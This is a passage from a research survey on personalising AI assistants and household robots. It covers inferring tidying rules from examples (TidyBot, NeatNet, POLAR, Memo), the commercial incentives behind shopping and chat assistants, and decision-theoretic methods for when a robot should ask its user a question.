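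The same incentives now apply to general assistants. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance personalises the opening questions its chat assistant suggests. ByteDance trains the system with DPO to favour suggestions that a ranking model predicts the user will click and follow with more sessions. In the live test, click-through rose by 9.4% and active days by 0.18%, and the company has since deployed the system to hundreds of millions of users. Roughly 20% of users had been opening the assistant and leaving without starting a conversation, so some probably needed a prompt. But the reward does not distinguish a useful conversation from one the person would have been happy to skip.

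Amazon's assistant has a similar conflict of interest. It answers by default from the shop's search bar, which Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) counts among "the most valuable real estate in retail". Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) promotes the assistant to advertisers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Amazon has blocked a rival assistant and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". Customers who want an independent adviser therefore have fewer options.

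The companies can reply that a shop with bad recommendations loses customers, and that an outside agent would have its own commercial interests. Both points are fair, and a shop has good reason not to sell peanuts to someone with an allergy. The shop's interests are more likely to diverge from the customer's when the customer's preference is weak. A person who would accept either of two similar kettles will probably buy the one listed first, which may earn the shop more.

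## Household robots and the case for inferring rules from examples

An online shop has a log of what each customer buys, but a new household robot has no comparable record of where a family keeps its things. Someone has to tell it, and few people would specify a place for each of several hundred objects, then do the same whenever they buy more. Many roboticists therefore want a robot to infer a home's rules from a few examples. If someone has put rice and lentils on one shelf and tinned tomatoes on another, the robot should infer that dried pasta goes with the rice and lentils.

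Inferring a rule from examples is hard because a handful of placements always fits more than one rule. A robot needs another source of knowledge to choose between them, and researchers have tried other people's homes, a language model's general knowledge, and further training.

### Learning from other people's homes

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) describes how the collaborative-filtering system by Abdo and colleagues handled unfamiliar objects. It looked them up in a hierarchy of products from sources such as shopping websites, then chose a shelf based on the user's preferences for familiar objects nearby in the hierarchy.

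Kapelyukh and Johns's own system, NeatNet, predicts exact positions, for example on a dining table or a desk. An encoder network takes a scene that someone has arranged and compresses it into a short preference vector $u$. A decoder network $D$ then takes $u$ and a list of objects $s$, and predicts where this person would put each one. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert D(u, s) - a \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(u)\big)\Big]$$

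The first term is the squared distance between the predicted positions and the real ones, $a$. The second keeps the encoder's estimate of $u$ close to a common starting distribution, as in variational preference learning. The vector $u$ is too short to hold the position of every fork, so the network has to record habits that affect many objects, such as being left-handed. For an object that was not in the training data, NeatNet uses a vector for the object's name, which lets it infer that salt belongs near pepper.

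The researchers collected arrangements from 75 people in a simulator, trained NeatNet on 67 of them and asked the other eight to rate the results out of 10. When NeatNet restored a scene that the person had already tidied, it scored 8.8 on average. An exact copy of the person's own arrangement scored 8.5, but with eight raters that is no real difference. NeatNet with a neutral vector scored only 3.6, which exaggerates the value of personalisation because a neutral vector can produce an arrangement that nobody finds tidy. A method that aims for a generally tidy layout is a fairer comparison, and it scored 7.4 on the dining table and desk, where NeatNet averaged 9.0.

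NeatNet still needs data from dozens of other people. It also learns from whatever arrangement the robot observes, so it cannot distinguish a coat that someone left on a chair and forgot to put away from one whose owner wants it there.

### TidyBot

Wu and colleagues used no data from other users. They reasoned that a language model has already learned a lot about what objects have in common, so it could summarise one person's examples as a general rule. The user types in a few placements, so the robot doesn't have to infer preferences from where things happen to be, such as a coat left on a chair.

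The prompt looks like a short Python program. It lists the objects and the receptacles (the places where things can go), then gives one command for each example, such as `pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")`. The last line is an unfinished comment, `# Summary:`, which the model completes. Wu and colleagues chose this format because language models are trained on a lot of code and the robot's software can easily read the output.

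In one example, the user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarizes these choices as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones go in the closet. A second prompt contains this summary and a list of new objects, and the model writes a command for each. Black socks go in the closet and a beige shirt in the drawer.

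When the researchers left out the summary, the same model put the black socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet. It followed the common practice of keeping socks and shirts apart, even though this user had put a yellow shirt in the drawer.

To measure this, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each had two to five receptacles, with two example objects and two new objects for every receptacle. The table gives the share of new objects that each method put in the right place:

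| Method | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Language model with no examples from the user | 45.6% |
| Copying the most similar example, by distance in a hand-built dictionary of concepts | 67.5% |
| Language model with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Copying the most similar example, by similarity of learned vectors | 83.7% |
| Language model with the examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
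| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Relying on common sense works better than random guessing, which would get roughly 30% right, but it still puts more than half of the objects in the wrong place. Writing a summary cut the error rate from 21.5% to 8.8%. A summary written by a person cut it to 2.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from writing the rule rather than applying it. The most common fault was a summary that only listed the examples. Another was merging two receptacles, so that "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" became "drawers".

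The model was a version of GPT-3 that is long out of date. An earlier version scored only 75.7% on new objects because it listed the examples more often. Current models usually reason before they answer, so explicitly asking for a summary probably helps less than it did in 2023.

### From a written rule to a working robot

The summary also makes it easier for the robot to recognise objects, because it doesn't need to distinguish between things that go in the same place, such as a jumper and a cardigan. TidyBot classifies objects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The language model extracts the nouns from its summary, such as "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing", and CLIP chooses only among those labels. On 222 close-up pictures from the robot's camera, it chose correctly 95.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.7% when the labels were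 instead the names of all the objects in the scenario, and to 52.3% when they were the names from every scenario.

TidyBot infers a second rule about how to handle things. From four examples, it can infer that the user wants shirts placed carefully and socks tossed. It then drives to the nearest object, classifies it, looks up where it goes and how to handle it, and puts it away, repeating these steps until the floor is clear. Each object takes 15 to 20 seconds.

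In eight real test scenarios, the robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Its overhead camera located 92.5% of them. Of those, it classified 95.5% correctly and handled 96.2% successfully, and these figures account for the whole result:

$$0.925 \times 0.955 \times 0.962 \approx 0.850$$

Once the robot had categorized an object, the language model always chose the right receptacle and the right way to handle the object. The failures came from seeing and grasping, even though the robot had help with location and navigation. The cameras were on the ceiling, and the researchers had entered the position of every receptacle in advance.

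The tests also favour rules, because people could summarise nearly every scenario in a sentence that led to the right placements, and each receptacle had two examples. Many real homes have a drawer of batteries, string and takeaway menus, and no rule predicts what goes in it next. In a separate survey, 40 people from the researchers' institutions preferred TidyBot's placements to the best alternative's 46.9% of the time, preferred the alternative's 19.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. They judged how well the placements fitted somebody else's examples, so the survey is good evidence that the rules are natural readings of the examples, but not that they would suit the participants' own homes.

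Inferring rules is riskier when the reason for a placement is a user-specific fact. Suppose the parents of a child with a peanut allergy keep peanut butter and satay sauce on the top shelf, out of reach, and crackers in a low cupboard. A robot could reasonably infer that spreads and sauces go on the top shelf and snacks go in the cupboard. It would then put a new packet of peanut cookies in the cupboard, where the child can reach it. More examples might eventually reveal the real pattern, but one sentence about the allergy would reveal it immediately. However, the parents can read TidyBot's rule and correct it, which they couldn't do with a preference vector.

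### Training the planner

*LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the weights of the model, a planner that decides what the robot should move and where. It works in simulated homes with several rooms, where the robot sees only part of the home at a time. As the robot looks around, the system builds a scene graph, a record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. The planner reads the graph, plans some steps, then plans again with the updated graph.

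The planner first learns by imitating demonstrations of good plans. It then goes through reinforced self-training, in which it repeatedly attempts tasks and trains on the attempts that score well against the human preferences.

Han and colleagues tested the planner on *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark in which a robot must find misplaced objects and put them where people think they belong, without instructions. Their preprint, *LLM-Personalize* (2024), reports an increase of more than 30% in success rate over existing language-model planners. In the first simulated home, the planner reached 29.6% on test tasks after imitation and two rounds of self-training. The other planners scored near or below zero, presumably because the measure penalises a robot for moving things that were already in the right place. Both kinds of training generally helped, but in the third home the test score fell as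 the planner overfitted to its training tasks.

These scores are not comparable with TidyBot's, because TidyBot didn't have to search several rooms or decide what was out of place. *Housekeep* is also weaker evidence about personalisation. Wu and colleagues group it with work that averages many people's preferences, so a planner may do well on it by learning where most people keep household objects.

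A written rule seems better than training for one family's storage habits. If the family moves the mugs to another cupboard, someone can edit the rule, whereas the trained planner would need new demonstrations or more self-training. Training makes more sense for skills that are hard to put into a sentence, such as searching a home efficiently.

### Knowing which shoes

General rules about shoes won't tell a robot which pair someone means. This depends on facts about the household, and the user may have mentioned them weeks earlier. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, propose a memory for such facts, called POLAR. It is a graph with three kinds of entry:

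- An object node stands for one particular item, such as one pair of shoes.
- A semantic node contains a single short statement about an item, such as who gave it to the user.
- An episodic node summarises an earlier search, including which rooms turned out to be a waste of time.

In an invented example, a user asks for "the grey trainers my sister gave me, the ones I run in". POLAR stores the gift and the running as separate statements, links both to the grey pair, and notes that the robot found the shoes in the hall after searching the bedroom. When the user later says they are going for a jog and need their shoes, POLAR compares the meaning of this request with every stored statement, retrieves the five closest and follows their links to particular objects. The model then chooses among those objects and starts looking in the hall. Every link has a date, so if the user buys new running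 shoes, the system can favour the more recent statement.

Lee and colleagues tested this in four simulated homes. The robot first carried out requests that described an object in full, then received a new request that made sense only in the light of the earlier ones. It succeeded if it stopped within two metres of the right object, and it didn't have to pick anything up. The table gives success rates for requests that depended on one earlier conversation:

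| Model | No history | Raw history | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.8% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.0% | 27.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 13.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 24.1% | 30.6% |

History helped every model, but organising it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate while hardly changing GPT-5's. The comparison puts POLAR at a disadvantage, because the raw history of 15 earlier interactions always included the one that identified the object, whereas POLAR had to find that interaction itself.

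When the home contained several objects of the same kind, POLAR raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate to 60%, from 20% with raw history, and GPT-5's to 37.5%, from 25%. Gemini's stayed at 25%. These round percentages suggest that each model had only about ten attempts, so the larger gains could be partly luck. When facts about the user had changed, GPT-5 improved from 7.7% to 13.5%, but GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse.

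Even the best success rate on requests that depended on one conversation was below a third. Poor memory only partly explains this, because the robot also had to find its way through the home, which notes about earlier searches helped it do. In a separate comparison, the model succeeded 31.1% of the time when given only the user's earlier requests and 36.2% of the time when also given POLAR's episodic notes. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do better.

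*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) demonstrates a real humanoid robot that uses OpenAI's newer Astra model. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and saves pictures of what it sees. When someone says they have forgotten their medicine, it uses these pictures to find the right drawer, opens it and brings the medicine over. The demonstration required no training in that kitchen. In a home where two people take medicine, however, the robot would also need to know whose medicine is whose, and a wrong guess could be dangerous.

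### Preferences about how to do a task

People also have preferences about how a robot does a chore. They may want it to set mugs down with the handles facing outwards, or to keep its arm away from the stove. TidyBot's choice between placing and tossing an object is a simple example.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 37 such preferences. Motion preferences concern the robot's path or speed. Skill preferences concern one action, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User profiles describe the person, and the robot has to choose an object or a destination based on that description. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

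The robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Li and colleagues measure how often the robot completes the task, and separately how well it satisfies the preference:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n\, d_n, \qquad d_n \in \{0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34, 1\}$$

Here $c_n$ is 1 if the robot completed attempt $n$ and 0 if it didn't, and $d_n$ is a grade for how well the attempt met the preference. If a robot fails one of four attempts and earns grades of 1, ¼ and ¼ on the others, it completes 75% of its attempts but has a satisfaction score of 37.5%.

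The next table shows results for π0.5, the strongest of the six models tested, before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The last column shows results for the fine-tuned model in layouts that were not in the training data.

| Preference | Completed, before | Satisfaction, before | Completed, after | Satisfaction, after | Satisfaction, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
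| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the robot completed nearly every task that had a motion or skill preference, but mostly ignored the preference. Both satisfaction scores are exactly what would result if every completed attempt had earned a grade of ¼, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the robot got the preference right a quarter of the time. Completion was much lower with user profiles because the profile changes which object or place counts as correct.

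After fine-tuning, the robot followed preferences well in familiar layouts but did poorly in new ones. For skill preferences, satisfaction in new layouts was about the same as before fine-tuning, but it was now limited mainly by task failures. The fine-tuned robot completed only 28.6% of these tasks, though it nearly always respected the preference when it did.

Fine-tuning on preferences can also damage other abilities. A model that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52.3% of ordinary tasks. Training on both together kept that figure at 91.0% and helped with preferences that the instruction only implied, for example through a remark that the mug had just come out of the microwave. However, the robot trained this way completed just 66.9% of the tasks with motion preferences.

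Combining preferences was harder still. A robot that had learned two preferences separately scored 58.3% for satisfaction under its training conditions, but only 25.0% when it had to follow both at once. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in the rest.

These results cast serious doubt on whether a robot can learn a family's habits from a few demonstrations. In this benchmark, the user states the preference in words, so the robot doesn't even have to infer it. The training data also contain more than 100 recorded attempts per task on average, far more than a family would provide. Demonstrations in a wider range of layouts helped more than extra demonstrations in the same layouts, which suggests that developers would have to collect data in many homes before the robot reached its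 owner.

### Robots in homes in late 2026

*ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the company Sunday, gives evidence that pre-training on human demonstrations helps a home robot adapt to new situations. It describes the model behind Memo, a wheeled robot that folds laundry. Sunday varied the amount of demonstration data in the model's pre-training and then gave each version the same additional training. Without pre-training, the robot folded clothes successfully 96% of the time in the environments it had trained in and 14% of the time elsewhere. With all the data, it succeeded in all 50 tests in both kinds of environment. Sunday also fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on one demonstration of a different folding technique, and all four then folded an unfamiliar garment in the new way. Four successes are a small sample, but they are encouraging evidence that a robot could learn a person's preferred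 way of folding from one demonstration.

In July 2026, Sunday reported that Memo had folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments without help in homes new to it, a success rate of 99.1%. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. The test excluded socks, bras and underwear.

That autumn, Sunday sent Memo robots to 20 families on its waiting list. It published the results on 4 December, and *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) relays them. Over several weeks, the robots folded 1,860 items of clothing in 121 sessions. They worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time and had no hardware failures. At July's average speed, folding 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, so people would have controlled the robots for about nine minutes in total.

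The 99.8% is a share of time, while July's 99.1% is a share of garments. A robot could work alone and still fold badly, so the autumn figure doesn't show that Memo's success rate improved. Neither figure measures how often a garment went on the pile the family had chosen, which matters most for personalisation.

Families can use an app to assign more than 20 types of clothing to four piles. The model receives these settings as part of its input, so it doesn't have to be retrained for a new home. The robot therefore uses the approach of telling one shared model about each user. With 20 types and four piles, about a trillion assignments are possible. Sunday could not have trained Memo on each one, so the model has to follow combinations of settings that were not in its training data.

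Memo's owners state their sorting rules, so it doesn't infer them. This is practical for laundry, where 20 choices cover nearly everything in the basket. It would be much less practical for a whole house, and other companies are already selling robots for a wider range of chores. *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes Weave Robotics' Isaac 1, which costs $7,999 and does basic chores as well as folding. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers home cleaning by humanoid robots. A robot that cleans for many households would have few chances to learn the habits of each, so it would benefit more from inferring rules quickly.

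The families in Sunday's trial could give Memo instructions, but they also wanted to know what it was about to do, so the company added a live display of the robot's current task and progress to the app. According to 周, people started 77% of tasks by voice at the beginning of the trial and 91% a week later. Speech is a convenient way to correct a robot that has misunderstood a rule, provided its owner can tell that it is about to make a mistake.

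A robot can sort laundry by type without information about who owns each item. Many families would rather have a pile for each person, so the robot also has to tell one teenager's black T-shirt from another's. Both shirts are in the same category and may look identical, so someone in the family has to tell the robot who owns each one, or at least label the collars.

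## The case for asking the user

The simplest way for a robot to find out whose black T-shirt it is holding is to ask. Supporters of asking argue that a system should do so whenever it is unsure of something that matters, because a wrong guess can cause more trouble than a question. A robot can also learn from one answer what it might take weeks to work out by watching.

### When a question is worth its cost

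Suppose a robot is 70% sure where a mug goes. A misplaced mug costs the user 10 units of annoyance, and a question costs 2. Guessing costs 0.3 × 10, or 3, on average, so the robot should ask. If it is 90% sure, guessing costs only 1, so it should put the mug away without asking. In general, with confidence $p$, a mistake that costs $L$ and a question that costs $c$, the robot should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

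The robot should therefore ask about the mug when it is less than 80% sure. If it is handing a snack to a child with a peanut allergy, a mistake might carry a penalty of 1,000, and the robot should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure. With one fixed threshold, it will ask too often about mugs or too seldom about allergies.

This rule comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version to language models. Let $b$ be the system's beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected benefit of the best action given those beliefs. A question $q$ is worth asking if

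$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer and $b_y$ is what the system would believe after hearing it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value of this kind if the answer would not change the system's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its actions. For example, a robot doesn't need to ask who owns which of two mugs if both go on the same hook.

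Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate all these probabilities, including how likely the user is to give each answer. They tested the method on a mixture of guessing animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing illnesses, where it earned 10. In an example where every question had the same penalty, their system kept asking about an illness for several rounds after a system with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, their system scored 5.01 on the mixture, and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. The model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help.

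The rule depends on two numbers that are hard to get right. One is the system's confidence, which has to be calibrated, meaning that when the system is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time. A robot that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will guess, with an average penalty of 3, when asking would have had a penalty of 2. The models Dong and colleagues tested were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for illnesses, where mistakes matter more.

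The other number is the penalty for interrupting someone. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which interruptions partway through a computer task made people slower, more anxious and more prone to errors than interruptions at natural breaks. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty that jumps after each question and then gradually falls, so the robot is less likely to ask two in quick succession. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes longer messages but not short ones.

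A stored answer is more valuable than the calculation for a single decision suggests. At 90% confidence, guessing about the mug has an expected loss of 1 each evening. If the robot puts the mug away every evening and nobody corrects it, then after two evenings the total expected loss from guessing equals the loss from asking once, and after that it is greater. A system that remembers answers should therefore ask more when it is new to a home.

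### APRICOT

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built an early system of this kind for putting groceries in a fridge. Like TidyBot, it expresses a user's preference as a written rule, but it considers several rules that fit the examples and asks questions to choose between them:

1. A vision-language model turns two demonstrations by the user into text.
2. A language model proposes five different preferences that fit both demonstrations, and the system treats them as equally likely.
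3. The system plans where the new groceries would go under each preference. If one plan is close enough to the best available, on average across the preferences, it stops asking.
4. Otherwise, it asks the yes-or-no question with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities and returns to step 3.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With five equally likely candidate preferences and reliable answers, a question that separates two of them from the other three gains 0.97 bits, while one that separates a single preference from the other four gains 0.72. The system therefore ranks questions higher when they split the candidates more evenly. Step 3 prevents some needless questions. If the candidates differ only about cheese and the shopping includes none, any of the plans will do.

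In 100 test cases with a language model playing the user, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that asked no questions was right 35% of the time. A language model that ran the whole conversation itself asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT but was right only 39% of the time, so choosing questions carefully helped more than asking more of them.

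Wang and colleagues also tested the planner on a real robot. In the most crowded fridges, it found a feasible place for 96% of objects and satisfied the preference for 89%. APRICOT had inferred this preference, so the result doesn't show that the fridge's owner would have been satisfied.

APRICOT also assumes that one of its five candidates is correct. In the example of the satay sauce on the top shelf, if no candidate mentioned the child's allergy, yes-or-no questions about sauces and snacks might never reveal it. An open question, such as "What has to stay out of reach?", would be more likely to.

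### ADAPT and Reflection-DPO

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated robot makes breakfast for 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or coffee before food, and five or six apply to a typical task. A language model answers the robot's questions on the user's behalf, and short programs check whether the robot satisfied each preference.

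Language models tend to assume what people want when they could ask. Reflection-DPO trains a "student" model to ask, with help from a "teacher" model that can see the user's preferences:

1. The student attempts a task without seeing the preferences.
2. At each step, the teacher chooses an action that suits this user.
3. If the two choose different actions, the student proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice.
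4. If adding this question makes the student sufficiently more likely to choose the teacher's action, the question becomes the preferred response. If it doesn't, the teacher's action does, unless the student considers that action much less likely than its own.
5. DPO trains the student to favour the preferred response over its original action.

For example, the teacher might add almonds to a user's cereal when the student would have served it plain. If a question about toppings raises the student's probability of adding almonds from 5% to 40%, training teaches it to ask about toppings. The table gives results for invented users who were not in the training data:

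| System | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions only | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, with access to the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Copying the teacher's actions made the student worse than it was before training, probably because it learned to act as if it had information that only the teacher had.

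Reflection-DPO satisfied 8.6 percentage points more of the preferences than the untrained model did, but it asked 7.2 more questions per task. With five or six preferences per task, this is roughly one more satisfied preference for every 15 extra questions. Under the penalties in the mug example, 15 questions carry a total penalty of 30 and prevent one mistake with a penalty of 10. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the training included no penalty for asking.

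The questions only partly explain why asking helped so little. Even the teacher failed to satisfy a third of the preferences, for example by toasting the bread but not buttering it. All these systems used Llama 3.1 70B, which is much weaker than current models. The benchmark also treats every breakfast as the first, whereas a real robot could reuse answers from earlier days.

### CLIPR

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a system that holds a short conversation with the user and saves the answers as a list of written rules. It starts from about ten example requests, such as a drink to go with a sandwich, each with several acceptable options. A language model works out how the options differ, asks about any difference the conversation hasn't settled, and writes the rules when it judges that it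 has enough information or reaches a limit on questions.

In one conversation, a user asked for drinks to be cold "always" and for no caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR's rules were to serve drinks cold and to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. The second rule isn't quite what the user asked for, because it would stop someone who eats at noon from getting iced coffee between lunch and 2 pm. The user can easily correct a mistake like this if they read the rules.

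CLIPR then tracks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. Once it has a record to compare with, it may ask again only if accuracy in the latest batch falls well below the average so far (1.5 standard deviations below in most of the experiments). If the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the threshold is 68%. CLIPR adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the current ones on decisions already made under the current rules.

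This last check protects good rules from bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. But the check could be dangerous when a fact changes. If someone who has eaten peanut snacks for weeks develops an allergy, a rule against peanuts would do worse on those earlier decisions, so CLIPR would reject it. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, which is reasonable for cold drinks. A rule about a new allergy should take effect immediately, without being tested against past choices.

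In simulated kitchen tasks, CLIPR chose what the user wanted 83.3% of the time. GATE, which asks similar questions but rereads the transcript for each decision, scored 64.0%. Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested both systems with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR was right for 84.0% of familiar kinds of request, compared with 69.5% for GATE. For unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, not a significant difference. Participants found CLIPR less frustrating and less effort than the alternatives, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

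This is fairly good evidence that a few questions can produce useful rules, at least for choices from a short list. But CLIPR also needs the user to accept or correct each decision. The simulated experiments took these judgements from stored labels, so they don't show whether people would keep making them for months.

### PARAssist and ambiguous requests

Sometimes a user asks for help without saying what kind. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) gives the example of someone who presses buttons on a washing machine and says "help me with the laundry". If the robot asked what they wanted, they would still have to specify the task themselves. PARAssist instead suggests specific tasks, based on observing what the person usually does alone and what they ask the robot to do.

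A vision-language model rates each of these tasks on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and lifting. A simple statistical model then learns which demands make this user likely to want help. When the user makes an ambiguous request, the vision-language model proposes ten tasks and scores each for relevance. PARAssist multiplies each relevance score by the predicted chance that the user would want help, and offers the top two tasks as questions. For a user who dislikes reaching up, fetching a shirt from the top of the dryer might have a relevance of 0.6 and a 0.9 chance that the user wants help, which gives a score of 0.54. It would rank above pressing the start button, which might have a relevance of 0.9 but only a 0.2 chance, for a score of 0.18.

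Aliasghari and Nejat tested this on videos of a user who handed over tasks that involved reaching high, bending down or heavy lifting, depending on the scenario. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the two suggestions involved the right movement and would have helped start the wash. Without the preference score, both suggestions lacked the right movement in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting.

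The preference score clearly helped, but the pattern in the videos was unusually consistent. A real person may keep a task because they enjoy it, or hand one over because they are late for work. The robot also took about a minute on average to produce its suggestions, and most people could have explained what they wanted in that time. With less reasoning, it took 20 to 24 seconds and succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet tested whether users like the suggestions.

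### Leaving an object alone

A robot can also do nothing. If leaving the mug on the counter carries a penalty of 1, a robot that is 70% sure should leave it there, because guessing and asking both have a higher expected penalty.

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes APOLLO, a system that can leave an object unplaced, mainly when it doesn't belong in the arrangement the user wants. APOLLO trains a small model for each user and room on five earlier arrangements. For every object, this model estimates the probability of each possible surface and of leaving the object unplaced. If the two highest probabilities are nearly equal, APOLLO refers the decision to a large language model. The researchers used a threshold of 0.15 on one benchmark, so an object with probabilities of 40% and 32% for its two most likely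 places would go to the language model.

The next table gives accuracy on a second benchmark, which includes objects that the robot should leave alone:

| System | All objects | Objects to put away | Objects to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small personal model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

The language model was better at finding the right spot, but it tried to place nearly every object. APOLLO referred 57% of objects but did only one percentage point better overall than the small model. A language model generated the users and their rooms, and the researchers partly controlled how many objects were to stay unplaced, so these figures are weak evidence about real homes.

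Referring a decision to a language model takes none of the user's attention, but it adds no new information about them. The model is given the same past arrangements and can at most interpret them better.

### The burden of answering

Questions tire people, and some kinds are much more tiring than others. Most of the personal reward models learn from comparisons between two options, and each comparison is a question to the user. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested how much work this involves for people who may depend on a robot's help. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing for a meal. They then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them, using three methods:

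| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free-form comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 |

At that pace, the full set of comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. On a standard workload survey, participants rated free-form comments as less of a burden than comparisons on all six scales. Comments also seemed less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though they took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was exhausted.

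The study is good evidence against asking people to compare every pair of options. It is a less fair test of comparisons in general, because a system that selected the most informative pairs, as APRICOT selects its questions, would need fewer comparisons. It is weak evidence that comments are better than a short questionnaire, because it had only ten participants. Shankar and colleagues could not compare the accuracy of the methods, since nobody finished the comparisons, but participants reviewed the rules a language model wrote from their comments and mostly considered them appropriate.

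The burden also depends on when the system asks. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo et al., 2026), 18 people wore smart glasses while they tidied objects in a simulated home. In one round, participants decided what to tell the robot. In the others, the robot asked questions either during the tidying or afterwards. Overall workload did not differ significantly. When the robot asked, people had less trouble working out what it still needed to learn, and when it asked during the task, they did not have to recall the context later. Eleven of the 18 liked being asked during the task best, but some participants felt interrupted and others preferred to wait until they had finished. A robot could ask each user once when they prefer to be asked.

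### Answers invented on the spot

A more fundamental objection is that the user may have no preference until the system asks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on cognitive science research holding that people construct preferences over time instead of simply recalling them. Someone asked where a new salad spinner should go may name the nearest cupboard without much thought, and a system that saves the answer as a rule will treat it as a settled preference.

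Unreliable answers also make questions less valuable. Suppose the mug has two possible places and the user's answers are right nine times in ten. Asking then lowers the expected loss of misplacing it from 3 to 1, whereas answers that were always right would lower it to 0. The reduction of 2 equals the penalty for asking, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

Ma and colleagues respond by having a language model keep a set of possible goals. The model adds and removes goals as the conversation continues, and compares sets of goals to judge which are more likely. In their example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", then decides on a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds "no dairy". The method works well for the vanilla cake, but if the shopper has a milk allergy, "no dairy" is a fact, and the system must not drop it even if later remarks make it seem less likely.

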